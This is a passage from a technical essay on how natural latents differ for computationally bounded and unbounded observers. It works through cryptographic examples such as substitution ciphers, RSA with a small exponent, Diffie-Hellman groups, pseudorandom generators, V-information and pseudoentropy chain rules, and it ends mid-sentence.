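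Shannon carried out the calculation in full for a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of the alphabet by the same secret amount, so it has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and encrypted a passage starting with "creas", from the middle of the word "increases". The correct decryption had a probability of 3% after one letter, 11% after three, and 37% after four. After five, it was the only possible reading. The uncertainty about the message fell from 4.1 bits to 2.0 bits at the third letter and to zero at the fifth. For simple substitution, which replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet, he estimated a unicity distance of about 27 letters, and trials with real cryptograms gave a range of 20 to 30.

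Unicity distance concerns whether a solution exists, and Shannon treats the work of finding it separately. He defines a cipher's work characteristic as the average work (in hours of human effort, for example) needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext. Two ciphers with the same number of keys can have the same unicity distance but very different work characteristics. Shannon was thus already distinguishing unbounded from bounded observers, though without a definition of efficient computation.

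### Ciphers that give the latent away

A large number of keys does not by itself keep the latent hidden. A simple substitution cipher has 26! keys, or about 2⁸⁸, too many to try one by one at any ordinary speed, yet newspaper readers solve these ciphers by hand. Shannon explains that a solver can test a guess about one letter without knowing the rest of the key, and so can recover the key a piece at a time.

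Suppose someone encrypts the same text under two independent scrambled alphabets. The word LETTER might become QXAAXM in one ciphertext and BJFFJO in the other. In both, the third and fourth letters match, and so do the second and fifth. The pattern of repeated letters across the whole text is an exact natural latent between the two ciphertexts. Anyone can read the pattern off either ciphertext, and given the pattern, each ciphertext is an independent random choice of letters to fill it. A bounded observer can do all of this, so in this case it has the same latent as an unbounded one.

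The same thing happens with every cipher that Shannon calls pure, a class that includes many of the classical ones. In a pure cipher, the possible messages fall into groups, and a ciphertext reveals which group its message belongs to and nothing more. The group is therefore an exact natural latent for two encryptions of one message under independent keys. In simple substitution, a group contains all the messages with the same pattern of repeated letters. In the one-time pad, a single group contains every message, so the latent is empty.

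The construction also fails if the keys are short, since a computer that tries a trillion keys per second can try every 40-bit key in about one second. It fails too if the same key is used twice, because X1 and X2 are then identical.

A subtler failure is that ciphertexts which each hide a message can reveal it together. Bellare, Boldyreva and Micali (2000) describe this for RSA, when a sender encrypts the same number m for three users who have different moduli but all use the exponent 3. Each ciphertext is the remainder of m³ on division by that user's modulus, and recovering m from just one is supposed to be infeasible. But anyone with all three can efficiently calculate the remainder of m³ on division by the product of the moduli. Since m is smaller than each modulus, m³ is smaller than their product, so this remainder is m³ itself, and an ordinary cube root gives m.

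For example, with moduli 55, 391 and 1,189 and m = 50, the ciphertexts are 40, 271 and 155. The only number below 25,569,445 that leaves all three remainders is 125,000, and its cube root is 50. The calculation is still quick with moduli hundreds of digits long. Efficient redundancy presumably fails, because it depends on what an observer can compute from each ciphertext alone. But the three ciphertexts are far from computationally independent. The remedy is to mix fresh random bits into every encryption.

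### An exact version with public keys

The first construction has a redundancy error of 128 bits because X1 doesn't settle which key the sender used. Public-key encryption can remove the error entirely. Let each observable consist of a freshly generated public key and an encryption of S under it:

X1 = (pk1, Enc(pk1, S)) and X2 = (pk2, Enc(pk2, S)).

The scheme must be perfectly correct, meaning the matching private key always recovers the message, whatever random bits were used to generate the keys and encrypt the message. Two different secrets then can't have the same ciphertext under the same public key, because decryption would return the wrong answer for one of them. So the public key and ciphertext together determine S, and H(S | X1) = H(S | X2) = 0. An unbounded observer can find S by encrypting every possible secret with every choice of random bits until it reproduces the ciphertext.

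Mediation is also exact, because the two encryptions use independent keys and independent random bits. S is therefore an exact natural latent, and the observables share exactly H(S) bits, even if S is a single coin toss. Some schemes used in practice have a tiny probability of failing to decrypt, and for those S is redundant only up to a correspondingly small error.

We can replace the first ciphertext with an encryption of a string of zeros, then do the same with the second. Because the scheme is secure, a bounded observer without the private keys cannot detect either change. After both changes, S no longer appears anywhere and the observables are independent, so the empty latent is again all the observer needs.

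An exact version needs only a one-way permutation f, not public-key encryption. Applying f a million times, starting from a random key, and taking one hidden bit at each step by Goldreich and Levin's method produces a million-bit pad for S. The observable consists of the encrypted secret, the final value of f, and the random string that the method requires. Because f is a bijection, the final value determines the starting key, hence the pad, hence S. Blum, Micali and Yao showed that such a pad still looks random to a bounded observer who can see the final value.

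### Observers with no key, one key or both

Three observers with equal computing power can disagree about whether the first construction has a natural latent. One holds neither key, another holds only k1, and the third holds both.

| Observer holds | Computes S from X1 | Computes S from X2 | X1 helps to predict X2 | Needs a latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | no | no | no | no |
| k1 only | yes | no | no | no |
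| k1 and k2 | yes | yes | yes, completely | yes |

S satisfies both forms of mediation for all three observers, but they differ on whether it is redundant. The observer with no key can't compute S from either ciphertext. The holder of k1 can decrypt X1 but can't tell that X2 contains the same secret, because S XOR G(k2) looks random even to someone who knows S. The empty latent therefore mediates for this observer too.

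The holder of both keys can compute S from either ciphertext, so efficient redundancy holds with no error, and S is a natural latent in every sense. The empty latent fails badly for this observer, who can decrypt X1 and encrypt the result under k2, so seeing X1 saves a million bits in predicting X2.

This efficient observer also knows more about S than an unbounded observer without keys. The unbounded observer has 2¹²⁸ candidates left after seeing X1, and still has two after seeing both ciphertexts. No amount of computing would identify S, because the ciphertexts don't contain enough information. Shannon distinguishes the intended reader from the codebreaker by knowledge of the particular key, and assumes that the codebreaker knows everything else about the system, including the probability of each key.

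In the public-key version, the public key already determines how every ciphertext decrypts, so the private key adds no information. It only lets its holder avoid an infeasible calculation. The holder of a private key and an unbounded observer who knows only the public keys assign the same probabilities to the ciphertexts, so they satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's condition of Agreement on Observables. They also find the same natural latent. In the first construction, the holder of both keys and the unbounded observer don't satisfy the condition, because given X1, the key holder is certain of X2, while the unbounded observer gives the true X2 a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁵.

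The definition of a bounded observer involves knowledge as well as computing power. For any pair of keys, a short, fast program with those keys written into it can decrypt both ciphertexts. The definition of a pseudorandom generator excludes this program only because the test has to be chosen before the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on information for observers with limited computation, includes the same condition when it describes a strong generator's output as looking random to any polynomial-time observer who lacks the seed. An encrypted web connection also depends on this difference in knowledge, since the browser and the eavesdropper may be running on identical machines.

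### Predicting without reading

An intermediate observer has neither key but knows how the ciphertexts are related. In the first construction, this observer has the string d = G(k1) XOR G(k2). Because X2 = X1 XOR d, they can compute either ciphertext exactly from the other. For this observer, X1 itself is a natural latent that can be recovered from either observable, but S cannot be recovered.

The string d is a million bits long. Modular arithmetic allows the same trick with a single number. Take the remainders on division by 23, and multiply 2 by itself repeatedly. The powers of 2 run through

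2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

and then repeat. These 11 numbers form a group under multiplication modulo 23, and any of them except 1 generates the others. Let g = 2 and h = 3, and let the secret s be a random number from 0 to 10. The observables are X1 = gˢ and X2 = hˢ. If s = 5, then X1 = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves remainder 9, and X2 = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves remainder 13.

Each observable determines s, because different values of s give different powers of 2 and different powers of 3. Given s, both observables are constants, so s is an exact natural latent. To find s from X1, an observer must work out which power of 2 gives 9. This is the discrete logarithm problem. It is quick to solve with 11 possibilities, but for suitable groups whose sizes have hundreds of digits, nobody has published a feasible method for an ordinary computer.

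Now suppose an observer knows that 3 is 2⁸ modulo 23. Then X2 = 3ˢ = 2⁸ˢ = X1⁸, so they can raise 9 to the eighth power and get 13 without finding s. They can also recover X1 by raising 13 to the seventh power, which gives 9, because 8 × 7 = 56 leaves remainder 1 on division by 11. This observer has X1 as an efficient natural latent, and the exponent 8 is a trapdoor for translating between the observables.

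The trapdoor doesn't help an observer find the secret. Someone who has only g and X1 can choose any exponent α from 1 to 10, set h = g^α, and compute X2 as X1^α. They then have everything the observer with the trapdoor has. So if finding s from X1 is infeasible for a random s, it remains infeasible for someone who also has α and X2.

Cryptographers have put this kind of translation to practical use. *Improved Proxy Re-encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage* (Ateniese, Fu and colleagues, 2005) describes a 1998 scheme by Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss in which a partly trusted intermediary converts messages encrypted for Alice into messages encrypted for Bob. The scheme uses a large group like the one above, with a prime modulus p = 2q + 1 and q in place of 11. If Alice's private key is a and Bob's is b, the intermediary holds only b/a, calculated modulo q. It raises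 one part of Alice's ciphertext to this power and passes the result to Bob, without seeing the message. The ratio is still sensitive, because anyone who also has Bob's private key can calculate Alice's.

### The Diffie–Hellman assumption

For everyone without the trapdoor, the relevant claim is the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Let g generate a large group of prime order, let h be a random element of it, and let s and t be independent random exponents. The assumption says that no efficient test can distinguish

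(g, h, gˢ, hˢ) from (g, h, gˢ, hᵗ)

with more than negligible advantage. In the second list the last two entries are independent. So if the assumption holds, X1 and X2 look independent to an outsider, who has no use for s or any other latent. The person who knows α, with the same computing power, can calculate one from the other exactly.

The assumption also lets us build the exact version with public keys. In ElGamal encryption, the receiver publishes h = gᵃ and keeps a private. The sender chooses a random r, multiplies the message by hʳ and sends the result along with gʳ. The receiver recovers hʳ by raising gʳ to the power a. Decryption never fails, and hʳ looks like a random group element to anyone who doesn't know a.

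Whether the assumption is true depends on the group. Modulo 23 there are 22 non-zero remainders, and both 5 and 7 generate all of them. If X1 = 5ˢ and X2 = 7ˢ, where s is a random number from 0 to 21, an outsider can raise either observable to the eleventh power and get 1 when s is even and 22 when it is odd. The same test works for large primes of the form 2q + 1. The parity of s is then a one-bit natural latent that an outsider can compute. If the assumption holds for the smaller group of order q, this bit accounts for everything that a bounded observer can detect the two observables sharing. Restricting the powers to that smaller group, as the example with 2 and 3 does, removes the bit.

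Some groups have a bilinear map, an efficiently computable function e of two group elements for which e(gᵃ, gᵇ) = e(g, g)ᵃᵇ. The new schemes that Ateniese and colleagues present use such maps. If a group has one, the assumption is false there, because anyone can compute

e(X1, h) = e(g, h)ˢ = e(g, X2).

The middle value determines s, so it is a natural latent for an unbounded observer, and a bounded observer can compute it from either observable. An outsider can use it to check whether an X1 and an X2 belong together, but computing X2 from X1 may still be infeasible.

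Nobody has proved the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption for any group in which cryptographers use it. In *The decision Diffie-Hellman problem*, Boneh (1998) calls the assumption "a gold mine" because it leads to efficient systems with strong security properties, and surveys what was then known about the security of the assumption itself. Confidence in assumptions of this kind rests largely on failed attempts to break them. In the 2026 blog post *New website*, a cryptography professor describes an unfinished survey meant to estimate how many hours people have spent trying to solve the problems behind public-key encryption.

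A large quantum computer would break the discrete-logarithm construction, because Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms efficiently. Any observer with such a machine could find s from either observable, making s an efficient natural latent for those observers. The first construction would be more resistant. The best general quantum search for a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and doubling the key length would restore the original security margin but raise the redundancy error from 128 bits to 256.

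## Two observables grown from one pseudorandom seed

Two encryptions of one secret have something in common because a sender put the same message into both. A pseudorandom generator can link two observables without any message. Let G stretch a random 128-bit seed K into two million bits, and cut the output in half:

G(K) = (X1, X2).

Given the seed K, both halves are constants, so K mediates exactly between them. If each half also determines K, then K is an exact natural latent with 128 bits of entropy.

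The definition of a pseudorandom generator doesn't guarantee this second condition. A generator could compute the first half from 64 bits of the seed and the second half from the other 64, which would make the halves truly independent. But suppose G's outputs are distributed like those of a random function. There are about 2²⁵⁵ pairs of seeds, and any one pair gives the same first half with probability 2^−1,000,000, so the chance of a collision in either half can be ignored. An unbounded observer typically needs only 150 bits of X1 to identify the seed, because the expected number of wrong seeds that still fit is then about 2⁻²², or one in four million. The observer can then predict the rest of X1 and all of X2.

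To a bounded observer, the output looks like two million random bits, and the two halves of a random string are independent. The empty latent therefore satisfies every bounded condition. Finzi and colleagues credit Yao with an equivalent definition of a generator, under which no efficient algorithm that has seen the earlier bits can guess the next one noticeably better than chance. So a bounded observer who has read all of X1 still can't predict the first bit of X2.

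The seed K would be an excellent mediator for a bounded observer who was given it, because anyone with K can run the generator G. K fails only efficient redundancy, because an efficient algorithm that computed K from X1 would break G.

All of this requires a strong generator. One weak generator multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder on division by 16. From the seed 1 it produces 8, 11, 10, 5 and then 12, 15, 14, 9. Anyone who sees the first four numbers can continue from 5 to get 12. Anyone who sees the last four can run the rule backwards by subtracting 3, multiplying by 13 and again keeping the remainder on division by 16. Either observer can recover the seed in a few steps, so here the seed is a natural latent for bounded observers too. Larger generators of this kind are also weak, and transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, can learn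 some of these generators from their output.

### A visible label on both halves

In the first construction, the bounded observer has only an empty latent. We can then add a label B, chosen independently of the seed, to both halves, so that X1 is B with the first half and X2 is B with the second. Anyone can read B from either observable. Redrawing the observables given B means generating the two halves from separate seeds, and a bounded observer can't distinguish the result from the original. An efficient predictor of X2 that has B also gains nothing from seeing X1. B is therefore a natural latent for the bounded observer under both definitions of mediation.

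For an unbounded observer, B is redundant but leaves the seed unexplained:

I(X1; X2 | B) = 128 bits.

This observer's natural latent is the pair (B, K). By Theorem 1, the entropy of (B, K) given B is at most ε_med + 2ε_red = 128 + 0 bits, and here it is exactly 128 bits. So Wentworth and Lorell's bound can't be improved for this distribution.

A forum post from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, gives an identity that accounts for the same 128 bits. The post measures each redundancy error by what the other observable would add about the latent, which for B is zero either way. For any latent over any two observables, the two redundancy errors add up to

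I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ).

B carries 128 bits less than the observables share. Its redundancy errors are zero, so its mediation error has to make up the difference.

The error grows with the seed, so it can be far larger than 128 bits and significant even if B is a long document. A generator that stretches 900,000 bits to two million would hide 900,000 shared bits just as well, provided each half still determined the seed. The bounded observer would still accept B as a complete explanation of what the two observables have in common.

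### One string with two sizes

The two observers can also find the same latent and disagree about its size. Let W be a million-bit string that G generates from K, and let each observable contain a copy of W and some independent noise. W is an exact natural latent, and a bounded observer can read it from either observable. It also satisfies both bounded forms of mediation.

For the unbounded observer, W has 128 bits of entropy and K is a shorter label for it. A bounded observer can't find that label. Suppose an efficient program could compress W by ten bits and then restore it. A code of 999,990 bits has room for at most one in 1,024 of all million-bit strings, so the program would fail on nearly every truly random string. Checking whether the program restores a string would then be an efficient way to distinguish G's output from random strings. Since G is pseudorandom, no efficient program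 can save ten bits on W much more often than one time in a thousand.

To the bounded observer, W appears to have a million bits of entropy. Haitner and colleagues describe the general notion of computational entropy, which assigns a distribution the true entropy of another distribution that it is computationally indistinguishable from. The gap between apparent and true entropy matters in practice when a system must pass the latent through a narrow channel. An unbounded sender could find K and send 128 bits, but a bounded sender who has only the observables must send practically the whole string, even though a bounded receiver could easily expand the seed.

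### Hiding runs one way

In the first two constructions, the bounded observer misses a dependence. Under mediation by indistinguishability, the observer cannot make the opposite mistake of detecting a dependence that doesn't exist. If Λ truly mediates between X1 and X2, redrawing them independently given Λ reproduces the same distribution, so every test, whatever its running time, outputs "yes" equally often on the real and the redrawn data. In particular, truly independent observables never appear dependent under an efficient test. Coincidences in a small sample can still mislead a statistician, but they are equally common in redrawn data.

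Less computing power can therefore add mediators but never remove one. It can also remove redundant variables but not add any, because efficient redundancy is stricter than redundancy in bits. A natural latent must be both a mediator and redundant, so each observer can have natural latents that the other lacks. In the first construction, the seed is a natural latent only for the unbounded observer, and the empty latent is natural only for the bounded one.

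The one-way rule holds only if no one has to carry out the redrawing. If the definition required an efficient algorithm for it, such as the decorrelator of Haitner and colleagues, a limit on computation could also make independent variables look dependent, as it does with the two parties' bits in key agreement. The same problem arises with mediation by prediction.

With an empty latent, the rule holds for prediction as well. Suppose X1 and X2 are truly independent and some predictor uses X1 to predict X2. Its expected loss is an average over the values of X1, so at least one fixed value gives a loss no higher than that average. A second predictor can hard-code that value and ignore the real X1. It takes no longer to run and predicts X2 at least as well. Independent observables can therefore seem dependent only when there is a latent to condition on.

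### A disagreement that no efficient test can find

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob give every value of (X1, X2) the same probability. Suppose that Alice knows the two million bits come from G, though she doesn't know the seed, and Bob thinks they are uniformly random. Alice gives each possible output of G a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and Bob gives it 2^−2,000,000. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's is the average base-2 logarithm of this ratio:

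2,000,000 − 128 = 1,999,872 bits.

In the other direction, the divergence is infinite, because Bob gives positive probability to strings that Alice considers impossible. Alice's natural latent is the seed and Bob's is empty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since its assumption fails by nearly the maximum possible for two million bits of data.

Bounded agents can't discover the failure from the data, because a test that showed noticeably more often than chance whether Alice or Bob was right would be an efficient test for the output of G. Collecting more strings, each from a fresh seed, hardly helps. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (2024) credits Halevi and Rabin with the first proof of a bound on how much repeated samples can help. If no test up to a given size has an advantage above δ on one sample, somewhat smaller tests have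 an advantage of at most about 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ on k samples. With δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ and a million samples, this bound is about one in a million. An unbounded observer needs only one string, because the probability that a random string has a matching seed is 2^−1,999,872.

If Alice is bounded too, knowing G doesn't help her predict the next bit. To work out its probability, she would have to search through the seeds that fit the bits so far. In practice she would place the same bets as Bob, so the two can have completely different models and never disagree about a bet that either can evaluate.

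If Alice is right, a short hint would settle the question. Anyone who learns the seed K can run G and compare its output with the data, and a match is overwhelming evidence that the data came from G. Keyed text watermarks also give one party a check that others can't perform. If Bob is right, no comparable hint exists, because only a search of all 2¹²⁸ seeds could directly establish that none of them produces the data.

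How common such disagreements can be depends on whether pseudorandom generators exist at all. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, considers distributions that an efficient program can sample. He shows how to turn any two that are computationally indistinguishable but statistically far apart into a pseudorandom generator. So if there were no generators, two agents with models of this kind could always expose a large disagreement by an efficient test. (Without the restriction to easily sampled distributions, a counting argument shows that indistinguishable pairs exist whether or not generators do.)

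Agreement under tests is still a reasonable standard for a predictor. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) judges a predictor by whether tests can distinguish between nature's outcomes and outcomes drawn from its predictions. It treats recovering nature's actual probabilities as a separate goal. If a random yes-or-no function fixes each outcome, for instance, recovering those probabilities closely is impossible without seeing the outcomes for almost all inputs. Bob's uniform model passes every efficient test of its outcomes, but it isn't close enough to the true distribution for Theorem 2 to apply.

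### Tiny mixtures

A better-known counterexample, with a small divergence and an obvious disagreement, comes from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024). The post shows that when two agents' distributions are within ε bits of each other, their natural latents need not match to within any fixed multiple of ε.

For example, a channel might carry a million random bits. If it works, the output X2 is a copy of the input X1, and if it is broken, X2 is an independent random string. Alice assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working. Alice's probability for an intact string is about 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, and Bob's for a garbled string is about 2⁵⁰ times Alice's, so the divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction.

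For Alice, X1 is very nearly a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X2 determines it except in the unlikely case that the channel is broken, which adds an error of about

1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 2⁻³⁰ bits.

For Bob, the empty latent is redundant without error and mediates to within about a billionth of a bit. Both agents therefore have natural latents to within that error, but Bob's carries no information about X1 while the other agent's carries a million bits. With N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ, the latents differ by N bits, the divergence is about M, and the errors are about N/2ᴹ. N can therefore be almost exponentially larger than M while the errors remain small.

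Alice and Bob can settle this disagreement by comparing the first 100 bits of X1 and X2. If the bits match, Bob's odds on a working channel rise from 1:2⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰:1, since a broken channel would produce a match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If they don't match, Alice knows that the channel is broken. Either way, both agents will then make almost the same predictions about the remaining 999,900 bits. The divergence is small, even though the data look different under the two theories, because each agent gives the other's theory a little probability and so can be persuaded by a modest amount of evidence.

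The two kinds of failure can also occur together. Suppose the linked case is two encryptions of a single million-bit secret under different 128-bit keys, instead of a perfect copy. The divergence between Alice and Bob remains about 50 bits. X1 is still a natural latent for Alice, though only to within about 255 bits, and the empty latent is still nearly exact for Bob. But now no efficient test can distinguish the linked case from the independent one, so bounded agents can't gather the 50 bits of evidence they would need to agree.

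| Alice's model against Bob's | Divergence of Bob's from Alice's | Efficient test finds the difference | Latents differ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated or uniform | 1,999,872 bits | no | 128 bits |
| Channel probably works or probably broken | about 50 bits | yes, from one sample | 1,000,000 bits |
| Probably two encryptions or probably independent | about 50 bits | no | about 1,000,000 bits |

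A small divergence and passing every efficient test are therefore not enough for natural latents to match, even together, as the last example shows.

### Proposed repairs

Wentworth considers three responses to tiny mixtures. One is to change the measure of closeness, since the two distributions are intuitively far apart. The largest advantage any test can have would be a natural choice, because it is almost 1 in the channel example, so agents using it would correctly see that the distributions are far apart. It is also almost 1 for G's output against a uniform string, but bounded agents cannot estimate it there. Wentworth is also reluctant to give up the Kullback–Leibler divergence because he hopes to connect the theory to thermodynamics.

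Another response is to require the natural latent obtained by redrawing each observable given the other. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the observables, but the agents now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies. An addition to the post a month later proves a general bound of this kind, which Wentworth calls mediocre because it includes a factor for the number of observables. This requirement does little for a bounded observer of G's output, because redrawing X1 given X2 means finding the first half of a generated string from the second.

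In the third proposal, both agents look for latents that are natural under a single true distribution, "as far as they can tell". If G produced the data, the true natural latent is the seed, but a bounded agent can tell only that the empty latent fits.

Readers of the post questioned whether anything needed repair. One argued that a short scientific paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system, so a small update should be able to change the latents. Another suggestion was that realistic agents would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and assign probabilities to the hypotheses. This works well for the channel, where Alice and Bob would share both latents and differ only in their odds. Bob could likewise keep the hypothesis that his data come from G, but if he is bounded, he can't work out how strongly the data support it.

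*Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a later forum post from June 2026, treats the fragility as a general feature of exact natural latents. It compares three measures: the entropy of the largest variable that both observables determine, their mutual information, and the least information an exact mediator can carry. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal, as they are for the shared seed, at 128 bits each. If two observables are copies of one random bit, a 1% chance of replacing one copy with a fresh random bit reduces the first measure from 1 bit to 0, but the mutual information only to 0.955 bits. The post calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem.

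In the discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their theorems aren't always robust when agents agree only approximately on the observables, but add that a version based on Solomonoff's theory of prediction is. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every possible program as an explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. It would recognise the output of G after seeing somewhat more bits than it takes to write down the generator and the seed. But no computer can compute its predictions exactly, however long it runs, and a bounded approximation would still have to search for the seed.

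## How bounded measures of information treat these cases

Entropy counts information that a bounded observer cannot use, and all the constructions so far depend on this. An obvious repair is to restate mediation and redundancy with a measure that counts only usable information, and cryptographers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several. Under most of them, a generator's output counts as random, as it does for a bounded observer, but none satisfies all the rules used in the entropy proof of Theorem 1.

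### What a predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use. A predictor sees either some side information X or nothing, and returns a probability distribution for Y. The V-entropy H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach when they see X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

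I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The set must allow predictors to ignore X, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information.

For the one-way permutation, let X be a random string of 256 bits, and suppose that the observer can apply f about 2⁴⁰ times and that no attack on f beats guessing. Without side information, X and f(X) each cost 256 bits to predict. Given X, the observer computes f(X) and predicts it with no loss, so

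I_V(X → f(X)) = 256 − 0 = 256 bits.

In the other direction the observer can still do a little. It predicts the first 216 bits of X at even odds, and once it has seen them it tries all 2⁴⁰ endings to find the one that f maps to f(X). This costs 216 bits. No efficient predictor does better, because drawing one sample from a predictor with an average loss of L bits produces X with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ, and here that probability is at most 2⁻²¹⁶. So

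I_V(f(X) → X) = 256 − 216 = 40 bits.

The backward information is the base-2 logarithm of the number of guesses the observer can make. Xu and colleagues write that one-way functions have much more forward information than backward information, which is true here but not always. If f copies half of its input and scrambles the rest, the backward information is at least 128 bits. One-wayness alone guarantees only that the gap eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

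The calculation also assumes that a predictor can draw samples from its own distribution. If it only had to report the probability of a proposed value x, it could answer 1 when f(x) equals the f(X) it has seen, and 0 otherwise. These answers sum to 1 because f is a bijection, and each takes a single application of f. The predictor would have zero loss, and the asymmetry would disappear. Finzi and colleagues avoid this by requiring a model to both evaluate probabilities and produce samples within the time limit. Mediation by prediction must include the same requirement. Otherwise the digest of a certificate would satisfy the mediation condition, because someone holding the digest could hash each proposed text and give probability 1 to the one that matched.

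V-information correctly distinguishes observers who have the keys from those who don't. If X1 and X2 are two encryptions of a million-bit secret, X1 gives an eavesdropper practically no V-information about X2. It gives the holder of both keys a million bits, because that observer's set V contains predictors with the keys written into them. V-information can also be estimated from data. Xu and colleagues prove that for a simple enough set of predictors with bounded log loss, the error of an estimate from N samples typically shrinks like 1/√N.

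### What processing can add

Processing data never increases its mutual information with anything else, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues show that V-information violates it. In their example, an observer wants to predict a label, such as the topic, from a message encrypted with RSA. If V consists of ordinary language-processing methods, the ciphertext is nearly useless for this until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with V-information, describes the same effect more cautiously, as a transformation making existing information more usable without creating any new information.

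The increase occurs only when the observer cannot do the processing itself. If V contains all efficient predictors and t is an efficient function, any predictor that uses t(X) can be given X instead and compute t(X) first. Efficient processing of the side information therefore does not increase the information available to such an observer.

Processing the *target* is different, and this matters more for natural latents. Take the powers of 2 modulo 23 again, with 3 as the other base. Let X1 be a random pair of exponents (s, t), and let X2 be another pair (u, v), also random except that

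2ˢ · 3ᵗ = 2ᵘ · 3ᵛ (mod 23).

The pairs (a, b) = (5, 1) and (3, 4) both give 2ᵃ3ᵇ ≡ 4 (mod 23). Whoever generates the pairs uses the fact that 3 ≡ 2⁸ (mod 23), but anyone can compute the common value from either pair. Cryptographers call this value a Pedersen commitment. It is an exact natural latent with efficient redundancy.

In a group with about 2²⁵⁶ elements, each observable has 512 bits and the common value has 256. An observer who doesn't know the exponent linking the two bases can't feasibly find a second pair that matches X1, because two matching pairs would reveal that exponent. With 2⁴⁰ steps, the best general method succeeds with probability of about 2⁻¹⁷⁶. Even after succeeding, the observer would have to pick the right pair out of 2²⁵⁶. Predicting X2 from X1 therefore takes at least 432 bits, so X1 saves at most 80 of the 512. But the observer can predict the commitment in X2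 perfectly from X1, which saves 256 bits. Applying an efficient function to the target therefore raises the V-information from at most 80 bits to 256.

*Data Checklist* mentions a conditional form of V-information, proposed in 2021, which allows for what an observer already knows. Applied to a latent, it would be

H_V(X2 | Λ) − H_V(X2 | Λ, X1),

and mediation by prediction, scored by log loss, says that this is zero. The commitments show that the condition is too weak in this form. The empty latent would mediate to within 80 bits, although anyone can read the same 256-bit value from both observables. A usable definition has to cover predictions of everything that an efficient algorithm can compute from X2, and not only predictions of X2 as a whole.

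### Entropy that passes every test

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby built their generators using pseudoentropy, a form of the computational entropy that Haitner and colleagues describe. A distribution has at least k bits of pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish it from some distribution whose true entropy is at least k. Later cryptographers named this measure HILL entropy after its inventors' initials, and usually define it using min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. For uniform strings, min-entropy equals ordinary entropy.

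If a generator stretches a 128-bit seed K into a million bits W, then W has a million bits of pseudoentropy. The two halves of a two-million-bit output have a million bits each and two million together, so by this measure they share nothing, and the empty latent is enough. Pseudoentropy also gives the right answer for the commitments. A test given both pairs can compare their common values, so the pairs together have 768 bits of pseudoentropy instead of 1,024, and they share 256. V-information depends on what an observer can predict and pseudoentropy on what it can detect, so they differ in much the same way as the two bounded forms of mediation.

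But adding a variable can lower the total pseudoentropy, which never happens with true entropy. The string W alone has a million bits of pseudoentropy. If the observer also learns the seed K, the pair (K, W) has only 128 bits, because a test can run the generator on K and compare the result with W.

Cryptographers use chain rules to limit such drops. Under the usual chain rule, learning an ℓ-bit string A lowers the entropy of X by at most ℓ bits. Pietrzak and Skórski (2015), in *The chain rule for HILL pseudoentropy, revisited*, describe chain rules for pseudoentropy as limiting the loss in quality as well as in quantity. Lower quality means that the remaining pseudoentropy is guaranteed only against weaker tests, or that tests may have a larger advantage. In the known rules, the loss in quality is exponential in ℓ, so they give no useful bound for a 128-bit seed.

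If the observer already has another variable Y, learning one more bit can greatly reduce the pseudoentropy of X. Krenn, Pietrzak and Wadia (2013), in *A Counterexample to the Chain Rule for Conditional HILL Entropy*, assume that one-way permutations exist and construct X, Y and a single bit A such that X has far more pseudoentropy given Y than given Y and A. The chain rule fails here even if it allows a massive loss in the quality of the pseudoentropy. The journal version, by Krenn, Pietrzak and colleagues (2016), shows that injective one-way functions are enough to make all the distributions efficiently samplable, and that lossy functions also give a counterexample.

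A lossy function has one of two kinds of public key, which no efficient observer can tell apart. One kind makes the function injective, and the other makes it map many inputs to the same output. A simple counterexample uses two such functions, F0 and F1, on random 1,000-bit inputs x0 and x1. One function, chosen at random, is injective, and the other has at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs. Y consists of both keys and both outputs, A is the index of the injective function, and X is the input to that function.

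Without A, an observer can check that X fits one of the outputs in Y, but it can't tell whether that output came from the injective function. If X were replaced with the input to the other function, no efficient test could detect the change. That other input has at least about 900 bits of entropy given Y, so X has about 900 bits of pseudoentropy. Learning the single bit A removes all of it, because the observer then knows which output to check, and only one string passes. The swap resembles deniable encryption, in which a sender under pressure can give a false account of a ciphertext and support it with plausible random bits. Krenn and colleagues trace their own idea to deniable encryption.

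This is unsurprising for an unbounded observer. It can compute A from Y, so X had no entropy for it to begin with.

### Where the mediator proof breaks

The entropy proof of Theorem 1 bounds how much Λ leaves open about a redundant variable Λ′. It first asks how much X1 would reveal about Λ′, and then turns the question round to ask how much Λ′ would reveal about X1:

H(Λ′ | Λ) − H(Λ′ | Λ, X1) = H(X1 | Λ) − H(X1 | Λ, Λ′).

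This holds because the joint entropy of X1 and Λ′ given Λ is the same whichever of them comes first. That is also called the chain rule, in its stronger form:

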